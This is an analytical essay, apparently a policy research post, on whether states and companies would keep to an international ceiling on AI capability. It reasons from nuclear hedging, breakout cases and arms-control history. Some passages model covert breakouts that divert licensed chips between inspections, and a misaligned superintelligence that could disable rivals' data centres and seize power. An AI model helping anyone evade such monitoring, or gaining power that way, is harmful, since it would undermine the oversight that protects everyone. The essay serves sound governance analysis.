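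The researcher concluded that an overhang should not be the default expectation for AI. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. Investors and students leave a field that a government has just shut down, and it takes years to get the talent back. Inputs also improve more slowly without their main market. AI is the main market for AI chips, whereas racing cars were never an important market for jet engines.

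These are good reasons to doubt that a large overhang would follow a full stop. They hardly apply to Plan A, which keeps AI researchers employed and gives chip makers more customers than ever. Plan A's ceiling would also probably collapse, with both governments spending whatever they could, rather than be cautiously repealed.

The naval limits between the world wars are closer to that case. The Washington Treaty of 1922 and its successors restricted warships until the end of 1936, while engineers kept improving aircraft. The US Navy entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added more than two dozen carriers during the war, including light ones. A naval historian's objection is that the war explains this building much better than the treaties do, and the surviving tonnage figures are too unreliable to settle it. The objection is fair as history, but it isn't reassuring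 about AI, because if a confrontation ended the deal, an emergency effort would begin just as the stored capacity became usable.

An overhang depends more on chips than on the height of the ceiling. Without a ceiling, developers use new chips for stronger models as the chips arrive, so little goes unused. With the same number of chips, a lower ceiling leaves more potential unused than a higher one, and a ceiling with strict limits on chips leaves the least unused.

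One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the deal then failed, the commenter guessed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which might be long enough to negotiate another deal. China's experience makes that estimate plausible. It has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced lithography machine since about 2019, and Reuters reported that its target for working chips is 2028. A member of the Plan A team replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would gain more from its chips if the rest of the world had given up theirs.

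The disagreement is partly about what the time is for. Another of the plan's co-authors gives the world a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of Plan A, if governments execute it well. The co-author's estimate is 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on computing and makes no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown at all. These are one person's guesses. The co-author also warns that a badly run slowdown could be worse than none, because it could end with the lead gone and far more chips in the world.

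### From more actors to a defection

Small risks add up when many actors run them for many years. If each of n actors has the same chance q of defecting in any year, and they decide independently, the chance P that at least one defects within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

With q at 0.2% a year, which is an illustration and not an estimate, ten years give these results:

| Actors | Chance of at least one defection in ten years |
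|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 86% |

To bring the risk from 30 actors back down to 6%, each would have to be ten times as reliable.

But most followers that defected would lack the chips to succeed. With the worked example's inputs, D = 2 years and a = 4, an actor needs a quarter of frontier computing to finish within a year, a sixteenth to finish within two years, and a hundredth to finish within five. At most four actors can have a quarter at once.

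Computing capacity is already concentrated, and large data centres are hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal under which chip makers could sell only to licensed customers. A new company in a country with few data centres might match the best permitted model and still need decades to get past it. If only three of 30 actors at the ceiling had enough chips, the ten-year chance of a defection that could succeed quickly would be 6% again rather than 45%.

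An overhang would remove this protection. An actor needs a quarter of what frontier computing was when the ceiling began. Once the world has a hundred times as many chips, that amount is only 0.25% of the total, and up to 400 actors could each have it. All 30 might then be within reach of breakout, including some that bought their chips only to serve customers. So the growth of computing under a ceiling matters more than the number of laboratories that reach it. Limits on chips would keep many of the followers harmless even if they caught up completely.

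The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A war scare, a published breakthrough or proof that someone was cheating would tempt many actors at the same time. For a given q, shared causes make it less likely that anyone defects in a given decade, because the defections bunch together. In the extreme case, where all 30 defect in the same year or not at all, the ten-year chance of any defection is only 2%, the same as for a single actor, but governments would have to deal with 30 breakouts at once if it happened.

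Each actor's yearly chance of breaking out could also rise with the number of actors, because each has more others to fear. If that chance is 0.2%, one of three actors can be 96% confident that the other two will hold back for ten years, but one of 30 can be only 56% confident about the other 29. In Katzke and Futerman's example, once progress on alignment had raised the winner's payoff to 9, holding back made sense only for a state that was more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. If each of the 30 actors treats the other 29 as a single rival, its confidence is only slightly above that threshold, and a small drop would give every actor a reason to go first.

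The actors also differ in how likely they are to defect. Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years at about 50%, and one of its co-authors puts the chance that a covert project overtakes it at around 20%. If the whole 50% came from the American and Chinese governments acting independently, each would have about a 3.4% chance of ending the deal in any year. Together they would contribute as much risk as 35 of the actors in the example.

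## How to judge whether an actor near the line will stay below it

The 0.2% yearly chance of defection per actor was only an illustration. We can roughly estimate the real figure for states from the nuclear record, which also helps explain why most of them stayed below the line.

### How many latent states built weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, worked with nuclear engineers to list every known enrichment and reprocessing plant since the 1940s. In a talk on the resulting book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he counted about 250 sites in 33 countries. Ten of those countries built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

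That share is probably too low to apply to an AI ceiling. A review of the book by Lodgaard divides the 33 countries by how far they got. Thirteen made only gram quantities of fissile material in laboratories, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but stopped there, and ten built bombs. An AI developer at the ceiling is more like the 20 countries with full-scale plants than the 13 with only laboratories, and half of those 20 built bombs.

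The sample has a serious flaw, however, because many of these countries, including the United States, built their plants after deciding that they wanted a bomb. In an earlier version of the data, which covered 31 countries, 22 had plants with a military purpose, including all ten nuclear powers. None of the nine countries with purely civilian plants built a bomb. This result is partly circular, though, because a plant that made material for a bomb counts as military whatever its owner originally intended. The data also end in 2012 and may miss secret plants.

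A yearly rate is more useful than a share. From 1970 to 2012, about 20 countries had working plants at any one time, and six to nine of them already had the bomb. The remaining dozen or so account for roughly 540 country-years, during which India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the line. That is about 0.7% per country per year, more than three times the rate in the earlier illustration. At that rate, the chance of at least one defection in ten years would be 19% with three actors and 88% with 30. Only North Korea crossed after 1990, so the recent rate is lower, but four cases are too few to say by how much.

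States that tried to cross the line often failed. *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a count by the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang, in which at least 29 countries made some effort towards a nuclear option, 19 tried to build a bomb, and 10 succeeded.

Forecasters who looked mainly at capability have tended to predict too many nuclear powers. In 1958 the CIA named France, Canada and Sweden as the non-nuclear countries that could have a bomb within five years, and only France built one. The dozens of nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s never appeared. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* attributes this mostly to the United States, which created a political climate that discouraged proliferation.

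### Three kinds of hedger

Part of the explanation is hedging, which Levite describes as a strategy between pursuing weapons and giving them up. A hedger can stay there for decades. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, object to treating the threshold as a brief stage on the way to a bomb. They define a threshold state as one that could have at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it, and they expect such a state to have a plan for converting its capabilities quickly and some idea of how to use its position politically. A civilian power programme needs neither, so evidence of such a plan is a better sign of a government's intentions than another hall of centrifuges.

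Narang divides hedgers into three types by asking whether the state faces an acute threat and, if so, whether a great power has formally promised to protect it. Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear energy, lists the signs of each type in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, an interview with Narang.

| Type | Acute threat? | Great-power protection? | Signs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hedger | No | Not needed | Civilian nuclear power, no weapons work, only fringe figures discuss a bomb | Argentina, Brazil |
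| Insurance hedger | Yes | Yes | Could make weapons-grade material, limited weapons work, occasional public discussion | Japan, Germany |
| Hard hedger | Yes | No | Can make weapons-grade material, works on weapons, mainstream politicians discuss a bomb | Sweden, Switzerland |

Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, quotes Narang's shorthand for three kinds of nuclear hedger. A technical hedger's position is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". An insurance hedger would build a bomb if a specified event occurred, usually the loss of its protector. A hard hedger says openly that it may build a bomb one day, but holds back because its politicians disagree about whether they want one. Narang expects it to start building if they come to agree.

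The types are useful because each has a different event to watch for. For Japan it is a loss of confidence in the United States, for Cold War Sweden a change in domestic politics, and for Brazil the appearance of a serious enemy. Narang's model, which also covers states that actively pursue a bomb, correctly predicts the strategy in over 85% of historical cases. Shaw objects that Narang studied only countries that had explored the nuclear option, so the theory cannot explain why most countries never did. The theory also predicts which strategy a state will adopt but not how long the state will keep to it.

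### What a state gains by staying below the line

A government is more likely to stay below the line if its position there is already useful. In 1977 a Yugoslav general announced that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that Yugoslavia had the least say in whether this happened. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) calls this kind of threat "deterrence by proliferation". It works because other governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons and will make concessions to prevent it.

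Fuhrmann describes two other ways to use latency. In deterrence by delayed attack, a state could build a bomb during a war and then use it. China has to consider that Japan, which has no bomb today, could do this. In deterrence by doubt, an opponent can't rule out that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Iraq had started a crash programme to build one the previous August, but it failed.

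All of these threats deter less than having a bomb. An attacker may expect to win the war or destroy the programme before the punishment comes. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, which would be too fast for any threshold state to respond. A state that carries out the threat by building a bomb also risks sanctions and the loss of its allies. And the threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and a colleague counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

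Fuhrmann's remedies address these problems. Working enrichment or reprocessing plants shorten the delay. High stakes make the threat believable, because a government might well build a bomb after an invasion but not after a brief violation of its airspace. Restraint reduces the risk of provoking an attack. A restrained state may talk about a bomb but has not decided to build one, and it avoids work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site.

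Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint. If other governments think that a state will build a bomb whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions to prevent it. A state can also carry out its threat to proliferate only once. A threshold state that crosses the line therefore loses the bargaining power it had from staying below it.

### Whether restraint pays

Fuhrmann tested the theory on pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies agreed. Fuhrmann matched or weighted the pairs to make them comparable, then compared how agreement changed in pairs where a country had become latent, by acquiring enrichment or reprocessing, with how it changed in pairs where neither had.

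When the newly latent country showed restraint, the two rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more alike, and the effect lasted at least six years. When it raced for a bomb, their policies became 10 to 32% less alike. Fuhrmann also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and rivals less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that the US allies among them eventually got more American troops. Latent states that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and risked arms races and preventive attacks.

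These results are encouraging for a ceiling, but they have limits. UN votes are very different from decisions about war. Governments also often choose restraint while relations with a rival are improving for other reasons, and the method can't fully separate the effect of latency from the effect of those reasons. Finally, Fuhrmann used evidence that rivals may not have had at the time to decide which programmes were restrained, and a government watching a threshold state has to judge its intentions without the archives.

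The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state very close to a bomb, able both to make fissile material and to turn it into a weapon, loses bargaining power because nobody believes its promise to stop. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, replies that a shorter breakout time generally strengthens deterrence, but accepts that the state must also reassure others. Japan fits Fuhrmann's argument, since it is close to a bomb and hardly anyone expects it to build one. Iran, which Israel attacked two months after the article appeared, fits Volpe's better, although Fuhrmann had already warned that American and Israeli officials doubted Iran's restraint.

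The disagreement matters for AI because actors with enough chips would be very close to the line under Plan A's ceiling. If Volpe is right, their promises to stay below it would be hard to believe even if sincere.

### Japan

Japan is the best example of a country that could cross the line quickly and hasn't. It has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s. It holds roughly 9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build a crude device within a year. Narang told Shellenberger that the usual guess is three to six months, but that nobody really knows.

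The American alliance is probably the main reason Japan has stayed below the line. According to Narang, whenever Japan's security has worsened, its leaders have hinted that they might build a bomb, and the United States has reaffirmed its protection. Japan thus gets much of what it would want from a nuclear arsenal without building one. Shaw reports that Narang also suggests a lack of domestic consensus may restrain Japan, but nobody has been able to test this while the alliance has held.

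Both restraints could weaken. Levite and Dalton note that the government is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them on its territory. Donald Trump has endorsed a Japanese bomb in the past, and if that became American policy, threatening to build one would no longer give Tokyo leverage over Washington. The threat might still deter China and North Korea. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) still lists Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as the three countries best placed to benefit from latency.

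### South Korea

South Korea has shown more interest in a bomb than Japan has, but is less able to make one. In 1970 the United States told South Korea it would withdraw some American troops, and a division left the next year. President Park Chung Hee's government began a weapons programme and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote that South Korea had to understand that its whole security and political relationship with the United States was at stake. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and never got the plant. Accounts differ on when the weapons programme ended, with dates from 1975 to 1981.

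Doubts about American protection led Seoul to seek a bomb, and the threat of losing the rest of that protection led it to stop the programme. American pressure did not end all the research, though. South Korean scientists separated a few milligrams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched 200 milligrams of uranium to as much as 77% in 2000, and the IAEA learned of this only in 2004. The amounts were trivial, but the experiments show that scientists can continue related work after their country stops a programme.

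In a 2023 poll, 76% of South Koreans wanted their country to develop nuclear weapons, and President Yoon Suk Yeol said it might do so if the threat from North Korea grew. Later that year, his government promised not to develop them, and the United States agreed to send nuclear-armed submarines to visit South Korea.

The debate has since moved from the bomb to latency. In July 2026, Levite and Dalton found many South Korean politicians and some former officials calling for latency and explicitly describing it as the capability to build weapons. Fuhrmann points out that South Korea has only done laboratory-scale enrichment and reprocessing, which makes its threat to build weapons much less effective than Japan's. That could change, because in November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which American officials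 had fought to prevent in 1975. If South Korea gets such plants after its politicians have described them as a route to weapons, it will find it harder than Japan does to demonstrate restraint.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina resemble the United States and China more closely in one respect, because neither had a protector that could order it to stop. Both had military governments when they developed uranium enrichment. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 said that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. During the 1982 Falklands War, a White House memorandum warned that a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability, and that Brazil would want one too. Argentina lost the war and announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium, but neither country built a bomb.

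In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Both countries can still enrich uranium, so mutual inspection has kept two rivals near the line for more than three decades without either crossing it. But this was an easy case, because elected governments had replaced the generals by then and neither country feared the other very much. Both governments already wanted to stay below the line, and the inspections gave them confidence in that choice.

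### What would restrain AI developers and their governments

The restraints that kept threshold states from building bombs would apply unevenly to the actors at an AI ceiling.

| Restraint | Nuclear hedger | AI company | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protector it could lose | Often the United States | Its own government | None |
| Suppliers that could cut it off | Sellers of reactors and fuel | Chip makers and cloud companies | Foreign chip makers and their suppliers |
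| Inspectors | The IAEA | Its government, and foreign inspectors under a treaty | Each other |
| An established norm | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | None yet | None yet |
| Risk from the technology itself | Accidents and unauthorised use | Losing control of the system | Losing control of the system |

A company is easier to restrain than a state because it has no army, depends on licences and electricity, and can earn a lot of money from permitted systems. If it crossed the line against its government's wishes, it could lose its licences, electricity and income within days. But its government may not object. Narang uses the term "sheltered pursuit" for states that build a bomb while a great power tolerates it, as the United States did with Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A government that feared it was losing an AI race might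 protect a company in the same way. Judging whether a company will stay below the ceiling therefore requires judging what its government would do if it didn't.

The United States and China are a harder problem. Narang's "sprinters" are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India, which were big enough that no one could stop them from building a bomb. The category includes only countries that built one, so it can't show that every great power will. But Germany and Japan, the largest economies that didn't build a bomb, both had American protection to lose. The United States and China have no such protector, and they would have the most chips.

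The norm against nuclear weapons also came late. Five countries had tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Swedish and Swiss armed forces were seriously interested in one through the 1960s. The treaty could start with five nuclear powers, but a norm against superintelligence would have to work before anyone had built one, and without an event like the bombing of Hiroshima to show people what they were trying to avoid.

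Restraint would also be harder to recognise. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Both could have built a bomb in about the same time, but only Argentina had an active enrichment programme, and only Argentina worried other governments. Building enrichment plants takes a lot of money and loses a country political goodwill, so having them is some evidence of what it wants. An AI developer's data centres would be almost no evidence of its intentions, because it needs them for its ordinary business. Inspectors would have to look for things a permitted business doesn't need, such as a finished plan for a training run above the ceiling or staff assigned to prepare one.

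### Whether the first to cross wins

For every latent state in Fuhrmann's data after 1945, at least one other country already had nuclear weapons. A country that then built its own still faced larger arsenals, so it gained protection from invasion but not control over everyone else. Under an AI ceiling, nobody would have crossed the line yet, so the first actor to cross it would have no rival with comparable AI.

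The nearest nuclear comparison is a 1984 proposal by the writer Jonathan Schell, which governments never tried. All nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so any aggressor would know that its victim could soon rearm and strike back. A 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy had relied on a similar idea. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* quotes the argument that if one nation seized the nuclear plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and so need not be at a disadvantage.

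The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such a world would be unstable because states would hurry to rearm, fearing that a rival would do so first and exploit its brief superiority. The economist Thomas Schelling worried that a state might start a preventive war if it feared its opponent was about to rearm. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* points out that this debate rests almost entirely on logic, because no such world has existed. No AI ceiling has existed either, so arguments about one have the same limitation.

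A lot depends on whether the others can catch up in time. Take Katzke and Futerman's example again, with 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race and 9 for a lone winner. This time, let the state that holds back while its rival races get L instead of 0, and let p be its confidence that the rival is holding back. Holding back is then worth 10p + L(1 − p), and racing is worth 9p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if

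p > (1 − L) / (2 − L)

With L at 0, the threshold is 50%, as before. It falls to 33% if L is 0.5, and to 9% if L is 0.9. Nuclear hedgers are near the safe end of this range. If South Korea built a bomb, Japan could build one some months later and be about as secure as if it had built one at the same time. Japan loses little by waiting, so it doesn't need to trust South Korea much.

An AI actor might not have that second chance. If it had as many chips as its rival and noticed the breakout after two months, it might finish two months behind. That would be bearable if the rival's superintelligence took years to turn its abilities into power, but not if it could disable the slower actor's data centres within weeks. The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence for the slower possibility, since it lasted four years and did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting its own bomb. But the United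 States had few bombs at first, and bombs couldn't design better bombs or attack a computer network, as a superintelligence might. Crossing the AI line is therefore probably more tempting than crossing the nuclear line was for most states, although how much more depends on how quickly a superintelligence could gain power, and nobody has built one yet.

### Whether fear of losing control restrains

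Fear of losing control is the one restraint that should be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb has no goals, and its owner mostly has to worry about how other people will react, whereas a developer that builds a misaligned superintelligence may be among its first victims. A government that believed this would have good reason to stay below the ceiling even if nobody was monitoring it.

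But the fear of losing control deters an actor much less once it expects a rival to go ahead. Suppose that whoever builds a superintelligence has a probability r of losing control of it, and that this would be a disaster for everyone. An actor that builds one accepts the risk r. If it waits, and its rival has a probability p of waiting too, it still faces a risk of (1 − p) × r, so waiting reduces its risk by only p × r. With r at 20%, waiting reduces the risk by 18 percentage points for an actor that is 90% confident its rival will wait, but by only 6 points for one that is 30% confident.

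The fear can even push an actor across the line. If it thinks its own project has a 15% chance of disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance, and it is only 40% confident that the rival will wait, then waiting carries an 18% risk of disaster (60% of 30%) and going ahead carries 15%. Developers can easily believe that they are more careful than their competitors, and those who do would find this argument attractive.

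The actors would also disagree about r, and the most optimistic one with enough chips is the most likely to cross the line. If each of ten actors independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 40%. Shared research would help by giving everyone the same evidence about the danger, but if that evidence were wrong, it would mislead all of them.

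## How restraint has ended: open withdrawal and secret programmes

An actor that decides to abandon restraint can leave the agreement openly, or stay in it and cheat. North Korea did both, and Iraq cheated for about nine years, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. These cases give some idea of how long a breakout goes unnoticed and what other governments do once they know.

### North Korea

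North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and started a small reactor at Yongbyon the next year, but it didn't let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but the IAEA's laboratories analysed samples from the plant and found signs of several rounds of reprocessing, beginning in 1989. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that waste from the reprocessing was hidden.

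On 12 March 1993 North Korea instead gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. In May the UN Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before it would have taken effect. The reactor kept running, and in May 1994 its operators began unloading some 8,000 fuel rods in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and came back with an offer to negotiate a freeze.

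The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, nineteen months after the notice of withdrawal. North Korea stopped the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the construction of two much larger reactors, and inspectors stayed to watch. In return it would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The 8,000 rods stayed in the country, in sealed cans. They contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for several bombs.

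The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but in the late 1990s North Korea secretly began acquiring centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted North Korea about the purchases in October 2002, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

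North Korea broke out openly, and still nobody stopped it. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council did nothing. China opposed sanctions, the United States was weeks away from invading Iraq, and an attack on Yongbyon could have led North Korea to shell Seoul. By July, about six months after the inspectors left, North Korea was telling American officials that it had reprocessed all the rods. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after its withdrawal, and the Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme five days later. By late 2009 North Korea had about eight weapons, according to a table in O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*.

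The test did not lead many other states to seek nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) describes how US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo that month to repeat the promise to defend Japan. The Japanese foreign minister then said his government was absolutely not considering nuclear weapons. The United States and China could not get such reassurance under an AI ceiling, because neither has a protector.

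Other governments had plenty of warning in 2003 but no effective response they were willing to use. Most of the work had also been done already, and the freeze had left its results inside North Korea, protected only by seals and cameras. An AI ceiling that leaves chips and model weights with their owners has the same weakness.

### Iraq

Iraq was also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, and early the next year Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its engineers relied mainly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make the Hiroshima bomb but had abandoned them as inefficient, and foreign analysts didn't expect anyone to choose them again. IAEA inspectors came to the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check reactor fuel. At the time, they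 looked only at material that a state had declared, so they never entered the buildings on the same site where Iraqis were testing calutrons.

Foreign intelligence agencies knew little more. When the American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. After the war a defector described the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military site, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, more than nine years after it had begun. Inspectors had demolished the main buildings by mid-1992. They could act that fast because Iraq had just lost a war over Kuwait, and the ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere and destroy what they found.

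Iraq also tried a faster route. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from two research reactors' highly enriched fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. It aimed to have the material ready by April 1991. Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found all of it in place. They came only about every six months, so Iraq could have removed the fuel soon after a visit and finished extracting the uranium before the next one. The schedule was probably too optimistic, because Iraq had no finished bomb design. Coalition bombing ended the effort in January 1991, though the pilots didn't know the programme existed. Outsiders learned of it only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run it, fled to Jordan.

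The crash programme was a covert breakout that used a lawfully held stock. An AI developer could similarly divert licensed chips between inspections. At the start of a ceiling, a breakout would take eight and a half months, too long to fit between inspections six months apart. After a hundredfold growth in computing, it would take 26 days in the simple model, which would fit easily unless inspectors monitored the chips continuously.

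### How long detection and response took

Iran and Syria are two more cases. Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000, and an opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in 2001. Israel identified it in early 2007 and bombed it that September.

In this table, each case starts with the first known secret work or, for the open withdrawal, the expulsion of inspectors. Nobody outside these governments knows exactly when their leaders decided to build a bomb, so the true time from decision to detection may be longer.

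| Case | From start to detection | From detection to effective action |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, secret enrichment | 9 years | About 1 year |
| Iraq, crash programme | 5 years | Bombing had already stopped it |
| North Korea, undeclared reprocessing | 3 years | 2 years, to the 1994 freeze |
| North Korea, secret enrichment | About 5 years | None |
| North Korea, open withdrawal | None | None before the 2006 test |
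| Iran, Natanz | About 2 years | 14 months, to a temporary suspension |
| Syria, reactor | About 6 years | About 6 months |

The typical secret programme in this small group went undetected for about five years. The real average is probably longer, because the list includes only programmes that somebody found. South Korea's small laboratory experiments of 1982 stayed secret for 22 years. But the Iraqi case led the IAEA to look for undeclared work and take far more samples, and satellites have improved since. O'Hanlon was still doubtful in 2010, because detectors can pick up shielded fissile material only from within a few dozen metres and inspectors usually need a spy or defector to tell them where to look. O'Hanlon rated the odds of a timely tip as "modest at best".

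In the worked example, a covert AI project with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs ten years. If it went undetected for the first five, governments would have five years left to act. If its AI systems sped up its research as it advanced, the project would take only 4.7 years, so it would finish before governments had any warning. Inspectors might find a hidden data centre sooner than a centrifuge hall, since it uses far more electricity. They would also be looking for one from the first day, whereas nobody was looking for calutrons in 1985.

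In an open breakout, the delay comes from the time other governments take to respond. The fastest effective response in the table took about six months, and it was an air strike on a weak, isolated state. The United States took nineteen months to reach a deal with North Korea. At that pace, governments would still be negotiating when an AI actor with half the world's chips finished its breakout.

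### How treaties between great powers have ended

North Korea, Iraq and Syria were weak states, but the actors that matter most under an AI ceiling are the United States and China. The treaties that limited American and Soviet, later Russian, weapons may be a better guide to how those two would behave.

Some treaties stayed in force while one side violated them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists two such violations, one by the Soviet Union and one by Russia. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, a location the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow. American satellites spotted it in 1983, after about four years of construction, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Russia later deployed a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)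 Treaty of 1987. According to the United States, Russia began testing the missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, and Russia kept the missile. The Soviet Union had corrected its violation when it wanted better relations with the West, but Russia had no such reason to give up the missile.

The United States has twice openly withdrawn from arms control treaties. TIME recounts that George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying it was no longer necessary, and that Donald Trump left the INF Treaty after the US government had found Russia in violation. The last treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump declined a Russian offer to respect its main limits for another year, and wanted a wider agreement that would include China,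 which was rapidly expanding its arsenal. A third country's progress could also strain an AI deal between the two leading countries.

The Strategist, an Australian security-policy site, argues that arms control broke down because states chose to withdraw, not because the system stopped working. That is mostly right, although withdrawal from the INF Treaty followed years of Russian cheating. Governments can use inspections to check whether a rival is complying, but inspections can't make either side want to stay in a treaty.

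### Schelling's nervous world

A ceiling could be dangerous even if nobody had cheated yet. Schelling (2009) made this argument about nuclear disarmament in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, when former American secretaries of state and a sitting president were calling for abolition. Schelling complained that hardly anyone had asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer.

To explain what it means to have the bomb, Schelling compared disarmed nuclear powers to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The useful thing to know about each power would be how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks.

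Inspectors couldn't remove this ability. Enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a freezer compartment. Radiation detectors would miss it at the bottom of a well, so only a whistle-blower might reveal it. Schelling thought that a responsible government would make sure it had fissile material for an emergency, and would have to assume that others had done the same.

Then a major war breaks out, or seems likely. Every government expects its rivals to start rebuilding, so it starts too. The first to finish has a few bombs and, for a short period, nobody else has any. It could bomb its enemies' laboratories and plants while demanding surrender, or threaten to bomb them unless its enemies admitted teams to dismantle their programmes. It could also try to kill the enemy leadership. Each government would regard such an attack as self-defence, because it would expect the same from its rivals if they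 finished first.

Schelling concluded that a dozen or more countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild nuclear weapons, with targets already chosen for a first strike, and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". The one peaceful way out he could imagine was a crash agreement for all sides to rearm together, each to a small arsenal, with the existing inspections still in place. But he preferred to keep the existing, fairly quiet arrangement among the nuclear powers.

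Every step in the argument is a precaution, so no one has to be an aggressor. The argument holds only if the first few weapons are decisive and arrive before others can respond.

### Replies from advocates of disarmament

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, disputes the first of these assumptions. Citing the historian Ward Wilson, Bollfrass argues that destroying cities has never won a war. Union forces burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. A handful of bombs is not an effective way to defeat armies, so a government that built them first could not simply dictate terms. The major powers must already have accepted this, or they would never have disarmed. They would also have agreed on a quick conventional response to any violation.

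Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a bomb, and that they could not have given up all their nuclear weapons without much better relations. A government would weigh the costs before rearming, even in a crisis.

This reply is fair when governments have already changed their minds about nuclear weapons, but it depends heavily on that change, and they can change their minds again. It applies poorly to AI because governments would accept a ceiling for the opposite reason, which is that they believed superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful. In Schelling's account, that belief makes being first so attractive.

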